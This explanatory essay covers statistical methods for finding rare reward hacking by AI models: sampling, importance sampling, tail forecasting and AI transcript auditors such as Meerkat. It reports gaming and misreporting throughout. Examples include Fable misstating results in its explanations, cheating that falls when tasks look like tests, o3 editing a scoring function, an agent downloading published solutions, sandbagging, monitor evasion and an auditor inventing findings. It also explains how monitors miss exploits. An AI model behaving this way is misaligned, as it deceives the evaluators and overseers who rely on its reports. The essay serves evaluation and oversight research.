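Each score is the average of the cheating rates in the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can add up to four percentage points. A model that scores 4.1% may cheat in about one run in 25 of every scenario, or in every run of one scenario and almost never in the rest. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the model for work like that one scenario. The rate in any one task can be at most the average multiplied by the number of tasks. Astra's 0.8% is more reassuring because it limits the rate in any single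 scenario to about 20%. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so readers can check whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few of them.

Each variant had only five runs, so one with no cheating in any of them could still have a true cheating rate of up to 45%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5's overall score runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The choice of tasks can also change how models compare. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus on another, unfinished benchmark. Fable's rate was close to zero in almost every environment, and it cheated in a substantial number of runs in only two.

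At first peralice thought the flagged runs were false alarms, but a closer reading showed that Fable had misreported its solutions. The numbers in its explanations differed slightly from those in its code. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have cleared those runs.

### One run from every task

When cheating is concentrated in a few tasks, a reviewer can do better by sampling episodes from every task than by picking them at random from the whole set. This is stratified sampling, with each task as a group.

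Suppose a test has 200 tasks with equal numbers of episodes, and the model uses an exploit in every episode of one task and nowhere else. The exploit appears in 0.5% of all episodes, so a random sample needs 598 episodes for a 95% chance of including at least one that uses it. A reviewer who reads one episode from each task needs only 200 and is certain to find it.

The saving comes from spreading the reading evenly across tasks. If the reviewer picks 200 episodes at random, some tasks come up two or three times and others not at all, and the chance of missing any particular task is 37%. Avoiding repeats helps even when the reviewer can't cover every task. A sample of 100 episodes from 100 different tasks has a 50% chance of including the exploited task, compared with 39% for 100 random episodes.

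The advantage shrinks quickly if the model doesn't always cheat on the exploited task:

| Share of that task's episodes with the exploit | Random episodes for a 95% chance of a hit | Episodes with equal numbers from each task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 598 | 200 (one per task, certain to hit) |
| 80% | 748 | 400 (two per task) |
| 50% | 1,197 | 1,000 (five per task) |
| 10% | 5,990 | 5,800 (29 per task) |
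| 1% | 59,914 | 59,800 (299 per task) |

At 10%, stratified sampling saves only about 3% of the reading. To see why, let T be the number of tasks and r the share of the exploited task's episodes that contain the exploit. The prevalence across all episodes is r/T, so a random sample needs about 3T/r episodes. With equal numbers from each task, the reviewer needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) episodes per task, or

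T × ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

in total, with the number per task rounded up. When r is small, this also comes to about 3T/r. Stratified sampling guarantees that the reviewer reads the right task, but not that they read one of the bad episodes within it. When bad episodes are rare even in the right task, nearly all the difficulty lies in finding one there.

A reviewer who misses some exploits lowers the chance of detection in the same way as a model that cheats only some of the time. If the model cheats in every episode of the task but the reviewer catches only 80% of exploits, checking one episode per task has an 80% chance of detecting the cheating. Reaching 95% takes two episodes per task, as in the second row, if the reviewer's misses are independent.

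Stratified sampling also makes it much easier to find every affected task. Suppose the model cheats in every episode of ten of the 200 tasks. Finding one cheating episode is easy with either method, since 59 random episodes have a 95% chance of including one. But a 95% chance of including all ten tasks takes about 1,050 random episodes, while sampling one episode per task finds all ten with 200. An evaluator in METR's position needs the full list to know which results to discard, and a developer needs it to repair the scoring.

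In this example, taking equal numbers of episodes from each task never lowers the chance of a hit for a given sample size, so it is worth doing whenever the episodes have task labels. If tasks differ in size, the reviewer has to weight the results by task size to estimate overall prevalence, much as the tax researchers weighted their audits.

### Groups that match the trigger

The saving depends on choosing the right groups. Suppose the reviewer sorts the same 200 tasks by programming language instead, into five groups of 40. The exploited task makes up 2.5% of the episodes in its group, so the reviewer needs 119 episodes from that group for a 95% chance of sampling that task. Since the reviewer doesn't know which group contains it, they need 119 from each. That is 595 in total, almost the same as the 598 for a purely random sample.

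Whether a grouping is useful depends on the trigger, the situation that must hold before the policy uses the exploit. In the 200-task example, the trigger is the task, so grouping by task separates all the bad episodes from the honest ones. In the goblin example, the Nerdy personality was a useful group even though it covered many tasks.

A combination of task and prompt may also trigger the cheating. Suppose each of the 200 tasks comes with ten equally common prompts, and the model always cheats on one task with one particular prompt. The exploit then appears in 10% of that task's episodes, so a reviewer who groups by task needs 5,800 episodes, as in the table. Grouping by both task and prompt gives 2,000 groups, and a sample of one episode from each is certain to include the exploit.

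If the model instead cheats at random in 10% of that task's episodes, whatever the prompt, those 2,000 episodes have only a 65% chance of containing the exploit, because only ten of them come from that task. Grouping by task or prompt can't raise that chance much, because nothing in the situation distinguishes the episodes where the model cheats from those where it doesn't.

Finer groups also mean more reading. If the task alone triggers the cheating, a reviewer who reads one episode from each of the 2,000 groups reads ten times as many as necessary, so reviewers can't keep adding properties just in case. When nobody knows the trigger in advance, they may have to form the groups from patterns in the transcripts.

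peralice tested a suspected trigger by adding one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating and leaving everything else the same. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

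If the effect holds more widely, Fable 5.2 cheats less when a task looks like a test, and some of its low cheating rates elsewhere may come from recognising tests. On this task, a reviewer would need eight runs without the line for a 95% chance of finding at least one case of cheating, but 42 runs with it. METR had warned after testing Sol that a fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to evade detection. Grouping episodes by task doesn't solve this problem if every task in the sample looks like a test, so the reviewer also needs a group of episodes that don't look like tests.

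## Exploits too rare for random sampling

Grouping episodes helps when the reviewer can guess what triggers an exploit. If the trigger is rare and nobody can guess it, the reviewer has to check episodes at random. By the 3/p rule, the reviewer would then need about three million checks for a 95% chance of finding an exploit that appears once in a million episodes.

Even an exploit this rare can matter in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day. A billion episodes can therefore be less than a day of use, and over that many episodes a one-in-a-million exploit occurs about 1,000 times.

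### Frequency times harm

If N is the number of episodes, p the prevalence and h the average harm each time the exploit occurs, the expected harm is

N × p × h

Suppose an AI policy runs a billion episodes. One exploit appears in 1% of them and wastes a cent's worth of someone's time in each, costing $100,000 in total. A second exploit appears in one episode in a million and destroys a $50,000 database each time, costing $50 million in total. The second exploit does 500 times as much damage even though it is 10,000 times rarer.

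The same formula shows when a random search is worth its cost. Suppose an automatic check costs 10 cents, the reviewer recognises every case, and finding one case leads to a repair that prevents all later cases.

| Prevalence | Occurrences in a billion episodes | Random checks for a 95% chance of a hit | Cost of the checks | Harm per event at which the search pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | $3,000 | 3 cents |
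| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 3 million | $300,000 | $300 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 300 million | $30 million | $3 million |

Each exploit in the table is a hundred times rarer than the one above it. Finding it takes a hundred times as many random checks and prevents a hundredth as many events, so the harm per event has to be 10,000 times greater to justify the search.

A deleted database or leaked password can easily cause more than $300 of damage, so a one-in-a-million exploit is often worth searching for. Average damage is a poor guide when a single event would be irreversible. A one-in-a-billion exploit has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a billion episodes, and finding it by random sampling would take three billion checks.

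The first occurrence a user reports can still lead the developer to the rest, but by then the exploit has done some harm.

### What 700,000 responses can reveal

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) test the limits of random sampling. They take real ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last response and have an unreleased model write a new one. Automatic graders then check the new responses for misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see whether their predictions were right.

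An audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 responses from real use found no new type of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at 0.0004%, but the reported limit was 0.003%, nearly seven times higher. The calculation behind it assumes that the audit would notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and it allows for as many as ten new types. A misbehaviour just under the reported limit could still occur almost 29,000 times in a billion responses.

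OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says simulating deployment can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

The simulation can also get the rate wrong. In "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A reviewer would therefore have needed about 176,000 simulated responses for a 95% chance of seeing a case, compared with about 8,500 real ones. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real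 one.

For rarer failures, they suggest deliberately sampling conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the bias.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard way to do this. The researcher makes the rare event more common, counts how often it occurs, and then scales the count down to correct for the increase. The tax experiment used a similar correction by giving extra weight to returns that were unlikely to be audited.

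With a language model, the researcher can take the opening words of an attempt from a second source, called the proposal, and let the policy write the rest. Let y be an opening, p(y) the probability that the policy would have written it unaided, and q(y) the probability that the proposal writes it. Let E be 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 if it doesn't. After m attempts, the estimated exploit rate is

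(1/m) × [E₁ × p(y₁)/q(y₁) + E₂ × p(y₂)/q(y₂) + … + Eₘ × p(yₘ)/q(yₘ)]

This is practical because a language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it would almost never produce.

Suppose that in one episode in 100,000, a policy opens its reasoning with a plan to cheat, and that it then cheats in half of those episodes. Its exploit rate is five in a million, so a random search would need about 600,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding an exploit. Suppose also that the proposal produces such a plan half the time. Of 100 openings from the proposal, about 50 contain the plan, and the policy goes on to cheat in about 25. Each of those 25 counts as 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, of an exploit. They add up to 0.0005, and dividing by the 100 attempts gives the correct rate of five in a million.

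The method fails if the policy can also reach the exploit by a route that the proposal rarely takes. Suppose that the policy misreads the task in one episode in 1,000, and that half of these misreadings produce code that exploits the flaw. The true rate is then 505 in a million. If the proposal misreads the task in only one opening in 10,000, about 99.5% of experiments with 100 openings will contain no exploit of this kind. Their estimates will stay near five in a million, about 100 times too low. In the remaining 0.5%, one such exploit appears with a weight of 0.001/0.0001, or 10, which raises the estimate to about 10%.

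The method is still unbiased, meaning that the average over many experiments is correct, but almost every individual experiment gives an answer that is far too low.

### Borrowing the reasoning of a model that cheats

In 2026, EleutherAI tried to measure exploits while they were still rare, using importance sampling. The group generated 1,200 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed checker, which accepted that exploit but none of the others. For example, one checker skipped every test if the code contained a particular phrase, and another accepted a validation function supplied by the model. Each problem included a hint that revealed the flaw. A second, secure checker tested whether the solution was correct.

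EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B to imitate examples of 14 of the exploit types, tested it on ten others, and dropped the last two because their problems were poor. It measured the true exploit rate at checkpoints throughout training by brute force, with 64 attempts per problem at the early checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, roughly 10,000 attempts produced two exploits.

Importance sampling needed a proposal that would write openings likely to lead to an exploit but also natural for the model. EleutherAI's solution, which it calls reasoning interpolation, has three steps:

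1. Train a copy of the model, called the donor, on problems paired directly with exploit solutions, without any reasoning in between.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers. About 34% of its attempts still end in a successful exploit, and the reasoning generally shows the intention.
3. Give the first few words of that reasoning to the original model and let it continue.

Because the training doesn't act directly on the donor's reasoning, that reasoning should still resemble the original model's, and the results support this. Any particular five words are improbable, but a typical five-word opening from the donor had a probability of about one in seven million under the original model, compared with one in three trillion for an opening written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The donor's openings led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude's.

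The estimates were still far too low early in training:

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate by brute force | Estimate by importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were roughly 100 to 100,000 times too low. Each early estimate typically depended on one to ten successful exploits with very unequal weights. The first brute-force rate is also uncertain because it is based on only two exploits, but its sampling error is less than a factor of ten in either direction. The estimates became reasonable only when exploits were already common enough to find by random sampling. Even then, the estimates were noisy, and two in the table are above 100%, an impossible rate.

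Four of the more complicated exploit types first appeared in the brute-force attempts at checkpoint 25. Their estimated rate there was 0.081%, close to the measured 0.099%. But estimates for the other types also came close to their true rates at about that point, so this doesn't show that the method works better for rare exploits. The estimate for the four types had fallen about 800-fold between checkpoints 6 and 15, while the model was being trained to cheat.

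### Exploits that began by accident

EleutherAI looked for the cause by searching the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 6, the reasoning for three of the four successful exploits contained no such word. The same was true for 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15, and by checkpoint 44 the share had fallen to 32 of 192.

Most early exploits therefore looked accidental. The model's reasoning showed no intent to cheat, but the code it wrote happened to exploit the flaw. The donor's openings were about cheating from the start, so they led to deliberate exploits and missed the more common accidental ones, which correspond to the second route in the numerical example.

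A monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of intent would miss most of these early exploits. Training rewards exploits whether or not the reasoning shows intent, so a reviewer should compare the code with the task even if the reasoning seems innocent.

An importance sampling estimate of the exploit rate may be 100,000 times too low, so it can't show that a training run is unlikely to produce a model that cheats. EleutherAI had hoped it could, because training would have no exploits to reinforce if the rate were far too low for even one to occur in the whole run.

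### A trend that predicted the outcome

The change in the estimates over time was more useful than their level. For each exploit type, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit would emerge, meaning that the model would eventually use it in more than 10% of attempts. It scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a type that emerged ranks above one that didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

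| Source of the openings | AUC at the earlier cutoff | AUC at the later cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Donor made from the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Donor made from an unrelated model | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The perfect score covers 16 cases, and the exploit emerged in six of them. EleutherAI warns that the test was probably too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had trained on other material and never learned to cheat, so the test mainly measured whether the slopes could distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. The training material also differed in style and format, which would have made the models easier to tell apart.

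A developer needs to know which exploits will emerge within a single run. Only eight exploit types are relevant to this: the six that emerged in the exploit-trained model and the two that stayed below 10%. If the types were independent, the chance of ranking all six above the other two by luck would be 1 in 28. This is encouraging but weak evidence, especially because EleutherAI chose the 10% threshold arbitrarily and tried no others.

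The model also learned by imitation, which gives a much smoother learning curve than reinforcement learning, where the rise can be late and sudden. An early slope may therefore be less informative in a real run. The developer needs examples of exploits to train the donor, and has none for an exploit nobody has thought of. EleutherAI's model did generalise from its training exploits to new types, but all the exploits involved programming problems with a flawed checker.

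### Estimating harmful answers with an unsafe copy

Importance sampling has worked better for harmful answers to dangerous requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by showing that many requests produce such answers only rarely. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, the most probable answer was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples each.

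To estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activity to suppress refusals. They then brought this version closer to the original, for example by having it write only the first part of an answer and having the original write the rest. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000.

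The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer. It therefore shows that the method saves work where random sampling is feasible, but not that it is accurate for harmful answers that occur once in a million samples. The accidental exploits in EleutherAI's experiment are a reason for caution about rates that low. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering.

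Another 2026 method, logit path extrapolation, mixes the logits of the unsafe version and the original model in different proportions. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into a probability for each possible next word. The method measures how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, then extends the trend to estimate the original model's compliance rate. In tests on Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increased.

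The method needed up to 30 times fewer attempts than random sampling to distinguish requests the original model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from requests it never complied with. This comparison measures how well the method ranks requests, and its estimates of the actual compliance rates could still be inaccurate.

One critic pointed out that the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose the unsafe model often insults users with a word that the original model uses once in a million attempts. The original also uses a second insult, which the unsafe model never uses, once in 100,000 attempts. Mixing in the unsafe model makes only the first insult more common, so extrapolating from the trend gives an estimate of one in a million when the true rate of insults is 11 times that. The example is hypothetical, but EleutherAI's donor failed in much the same way.

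A developer who only wants to find rare behaviour, without measuring it, can avoid some of these problems. Goodfire, an AI research company, compares a model's logits before and after a stage of training and exaggerates the difference:

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

With a positive α, the model behaves as if training had gone further in the same direction, so a behaviour that normally occurs once in a million samples can appear after far fewer. This method needs no examples of the exploit and no unsafe copy of the model. But it doesn't show how common the behaviour is in the real model, or whether it would ever have occurred in practice.

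### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues estimate a different kind of rare event. Some queries are much more likely than others to produce a bad response, so they define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one random response to it shows the behaviour in question. A developer can measure this probability for 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 100,000 queries.

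The forecast relies on a pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the average number of queries needed to find one that high, then extend the line to make the forecast.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, so the worst of 10,000 should have a probability of 1%, and the worst of 100,000 should have 10%. A behaviour that looks negligible in a test of 1,000 queries can therefore appear in about 10% of responses to at least one query after release.

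The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

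Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate directly, but a real harmful answer, like a real exploit, can take many forms. In a smaller test with actual responses, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries and assumed that the new queries were of the same kind as the old ones. They also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. A reviewer could apply the same method to programming tasks by measuring how often a model cheats on each one, but the method can only extend a gradual trend. If only one task in 100,000 contains the loophole, a test of 1,000 tasks will probably miss it, and the ten highest scores then can't be used to predict the sudden jump in cheating on tasks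 that do contain it.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

A method called splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. Suppose 10% of responses are longer than some limit, 10% of those pass a higher limit, and so on. After six steps the probability is one in a million, but the researcher only has to estimate a one-in-ten probability at each step. At each stage, the method keeps the most extreme cases and changes them slightly to produce new ones.

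Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. They needed as few as 200 responses for an estimate and no access to the model's internals. However, they used a mathematical procedure that strings word fragments together to create the prompts, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

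Splitting also needs a measure of how close a case is to the rare event. Length provides one for overlong responses, but a policy either overwrites a test file or doesn't. To look for this exploit in stages, a reviewer would first have to define what counts as getting closer to it.

Any of these estimates can be too low, which can lead a developer to release a dangerous model, or too high, which wastes auditing effort. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on very small models and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest events. A version of splitting usually did best when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could beat it when underestimates counted much more.

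The harm formula can help a developer choose between estimation methods. A balanced estimate is best for an exploit that wastes a few cents, but a method that errs on the high side is safer for one that could destroy a company's records.

### Why a narrow trigger keeps an exploit rare

An exploit's prevalence is the share of episodes that contain its trigger, t, multiplied by the share of those in which the policy uses it, r:

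p = t × r

An exploit's prevalence can't be higher than t, the fraction of episodes that contain its trigger, even if the policy uses the exploit at every opportunity. If one episode in a million contains the trigger, training can never make the exploit more common than one in a million.

An exploit with a very rare trigger may never spread, because training may never reward it. Suppose a training run has ten million episodes, ten of which contain the trigger, and the policy initially uses the exploit in 1% of such episodes. The chance that training rewards the exploit even once is less than 10%, so its use will probably never start to grow, and it will stay too rare for random sampling to find. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, the policy would have 10,000 opportunities and be rewarded about 100 times, even if it still used the exploit in only 1% of them. Those rewards could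 start the rapid growth seen in the planted-loophole experiments.

For the same reason, training rarely discourages such an exploit, so a policy that has learned to cheat on common tasks may also cheat the first time it encounters the rare trigger. How likely this is depends on the model. In earlier experiments, EleutherAI had more trouble than expected getting models to reward hack through reinforcement learning, and suspected that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize reward hacking from one programming problem to another. Such a model would have to learn each narrow exploit separately, and might never encounter most of them often enough to learn them.

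A trigger can be as narrow as a choice of words. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of their harmful requests 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the reworded versions. A reviewer would have needed about three million answers to the original wording for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, but only 15 answers to the reworded version.

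Triggers can also become more common after training without any change in the policy. Suppose an exploit depends on a file format that appears in one training task in a million, and a hospital then adopts that format for all its records. If the policy cheats whenever the format appears, the exploit goes from one episode in a million to every episode at that hospital. A reviewer there could find it by reading one transcript, while a reviewer sampling the developer's training data would still need to read three million.

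## Reading thousands of transcripts with fallible reviewers

People can't read three million transcripts, so AI reviewers do most of the searching for rare exploits. A language model flags suspicious transcripts, and people check them. The model can miss exploits, as in the earlier calculations, but it can also raise false alarms. When exploits are rare, most flags are false alarms, so people spend most of their review time on episodes where nothing went wrong.

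### How good the reviewers are

Testing a reviewer requires transcripts already known to be honest or not. METR (2025) published MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. When METR used language models to detect misbehaviour, the best models caught 80% to 90% of it while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest transcripts.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. At the same false-alarm rate, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives the reward-hacking figure as about 98%. In one case that every reviewer caught, o3 found that it shared a software library with the grading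 program and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

The 98% figure may be too optimistic for exploits that nobody has seen before. MALT has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, so 98% would mean about two misses. METR found these examples through abnormal scores, keyword searches and automatic classifiers, so exploits that these methods miss are probably scarce in the collection. The IRS has the same problem when it estimates tax evasion from what its own auditors find.

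Sensitivity also depends on the transcript and on the exploit. In *RH-Detect*, the four strongest models caught 25 to 28 percentage points fewer exploits in the two sources with long records of tool use than in the others. The same models were at least 98% accurate on tampering with the reward itself, but only 54% to 72% accurate on interference with the surrounding software, such as changing a time limit. (The second range comes from at most 43 examples.)

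### When to believe a flag

Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of honest episodes that the reviewer flags. As before, s is the sensitivity and p is the prevalence. The chance that a flag is right is then

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The table uses a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last column assumes that people recognise a real exploit when they check a flag.

| Prevalence | Real exploits flagged per 10,000 episodes | False alarms per 10,000 episodes | Chance that a flag is right | Flags to check for a 95% chance of a real exploit |
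|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% | 155 |
| 1% | 98 | 495 | 17% | 17 |
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 69% | 3 |
| 50% | 4,900 | 250 | 95% | 1 |

As an exploit spreads from 1% to 50% of episodes, the number of flags rises almost ninefold and each flag becomes much more likely to be correct. OpenTools mentions 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. These two error rates would produce that ratio at a prevalence of about 3.3%.

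Prevalence varies widely across real collections of transcripts. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, AI judges classified about 57% of 1,258 runs as reward hacking. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2%, and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. A flag from the reviewer in the table would be right 96% of the time at a prevalence of 57%, but only 29% of the time at 2%.

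Even unreliable flags save people a lot of reading. At a prevalence of 1%, people need to check 17 flags instead of 299 random episodes. As exploits get rarer, the saving approaches s/f, about 20-fold here. For an exploit that appears once in a million episodes, people would still have to check about 150,000 flags, and the AI reviewer would have to read about three million episodes to produce them.

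Catching the last 2% of exploits would hardly make flags more reliable. If 1% of transcripts contain exploits, a reviewer that catches all of them but has a 5% false-alarm rate is still right in only 17% of its flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% raises that to 50%. The detectors in *RH-Detect* had false-alarm rates from 2.2% to 35.3%, so the choice of reviewer matters a lot. At 35.3% and the same prevalence, fewer than 3% of flags would be right even if the reviewer caught every exploit.

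One source of false alarms is honest failure, which can look like cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compared monitors on transcripts of honest failures and attempts to cheat, and found that a more capable monitor was better at telling them apart. When the monitors tried a version of the task themselves, the strongest succeeded in nine of ten attempts and a weaker one in two of ten. A reviewer that can't do a task may have trouble judging why another model failed at it.

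Training a reviewer can also make it worse. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an AI auditor for alarming findings or for identifying a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it had not established, which is itself reward hacking. To keep false alarms low, they had to include targets with nothing planted, which made up half of the training for their best version.

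### Measuring prevalence with imperfect flags

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are not yet suitable where people must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this. If F is the share of episodes the reviewer flags, the estimated prevalence is

(F − f) / (s − f)

At a prevalence of 1%, the reviewer in the table flags 5.93% of episodes, and the formula correctly turns this into 1%.

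For rare exploits, though, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. Suppose f is actually 4% on a new set of tasks, but the developer still assumes 5%. The reviewer then flags 4.94% of episodes, and the estimated prevalence falls slightly below zero. At a true prevalence of 50%, the same mistake lowers the estimate only to 49.5%. A developer can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of the flags by hand to see how many are false alarms on the new tasks.

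### Flags that come in groups

Because real exploits repeat, a developer can find them even when single flags are unreliable. Suppose a training run has 1,000 environments, and ten of them have a flaw that the policy exploits in half of its episodes there. The overall prevalence is then 0.5%, and a single flag is right only 9% of the time.

Now suppose the AI reviewer reads 20 episodes from every environment, and people investigate only environments with at least five flags. Nearly all ten flawed environments reach this threshold. Each of the 990 environments without flaws has only a 0.26% chance of reaching it, so two or three of them do as well. About 80% of the investigations find a real exploit.

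This assumes that false alarms are independent, but some legitimate tasks look suspicious every time, for instance because they require the model to edit a test file. Their false alarms form groups that look much like groups of real exploits, and a person still has to tell them apart.

The developer in this example knew which environment each episode came from. If exploits follow some other pattern, the reviewer has to form groups from the contents of the transcripts. Meerkat, an auditing system from April 2026, does this. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, describe how it works:

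1. Meerkat converts each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content, then uses these numbers to put similar transcripts into groups and similar groups into larger ones.
2. An AI agent receives the groups and a plain-language rule, such as a ban on passing tests by a shortcut. It can skip groups that look harmless and compare transcripts in suspicious ones. It gives every transcript a score for suspicion and says whether the collection as a whole breaks the rule.
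3. In real collections, which have no answer key, the researchers check the findings by hand.

Meerkat can also find misuse that can't be seen in any single transcript. In one example, someone asks for a program that encrypts files in one conversation and for a page demanding payment in another. Together, the program and the page make ransomware. In tests with this kind of misuse, Meerkat often did far better than a monitor that read each transcript separately.

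Most reward exploits are visible in a single transcript, so grouping transcripts helps less. Stein and colleagues tested this on collections of 10, 25, 50 and 100 transcripts. At each size, 25 collections contained cheating and 25 did not. Among those with cheating, each ten-transcript collection had one bad transcript, and in the larger collections at most 5% of transcripts were bad.

They measured how well each method ranked the bad transcripts above the honest ones, using a score called average precision. If a collection has one bad transcript, the score is 1 divided by its position in the ranking, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. The results for collections of 100 were mixed:

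| Transcripts and reviewing model | Meerkat | Each transcript read separately | Agent without groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, Qwen3.5 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| ImpossibleBench, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| TRACE, Qwen3.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| TRACE, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.31 | 0.33 | Not reported |

ImpossibleBench consists of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Grouping helped there, although two other methods beat Meerkat when GPT-5.4-mini was the reviewer. TRACE contains other exploits in coding tasks, and the simple monitor did about as well as Meerkat on them. Both methods did worse on TRACE as the collections grew. With Qwen3.5, Meerkat's score fell from 0.76 for ten transcripts to 0.48 for 100, presumably because a larger collection has more honest transcripts that can look suspicious.

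### Cheating by models and cheating by developers

Stein and colleagues also ran Meerkat on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters. They audited 464 successful runs from a public collection, covering 40 tasks and 19 models. Meerkat flagged 36 for looking up solutions. The researchers checked these by hand and concluded that 16 had succeeded by cheating, 11 had tried to cheat but then solved the task legitimately, and nine were false alarms.

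A flag was therefore right 75% of the time if attempted cheating counts, and 44% if only successful cheating does. Nine false alarms among the remaining 437 runs is a rate of about 2%, assuming Meerkat missed no cheating.

Meerkat found 16 cases, while the largest earlier audit, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found four. However, CAISI tested two models under controlled conditions, while Meerkat examined public runs from many more, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from a better method. NIST (2025), the standards agency that includes CAISI, had already urged other evaluators to use transcript analysis tools to look for cheating.

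The CyBench cheating was repetitive, even across four models. In one run, GPT-5.3-Codex worked on a code-breaking problem for about 20 turns, gave up, searched the web for a published solution, then downloaded and ran it. At a prevalence of 3.4%, checking about 86 random runs would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. An evaluator could then have searched all the other runs for visits to solution pages.

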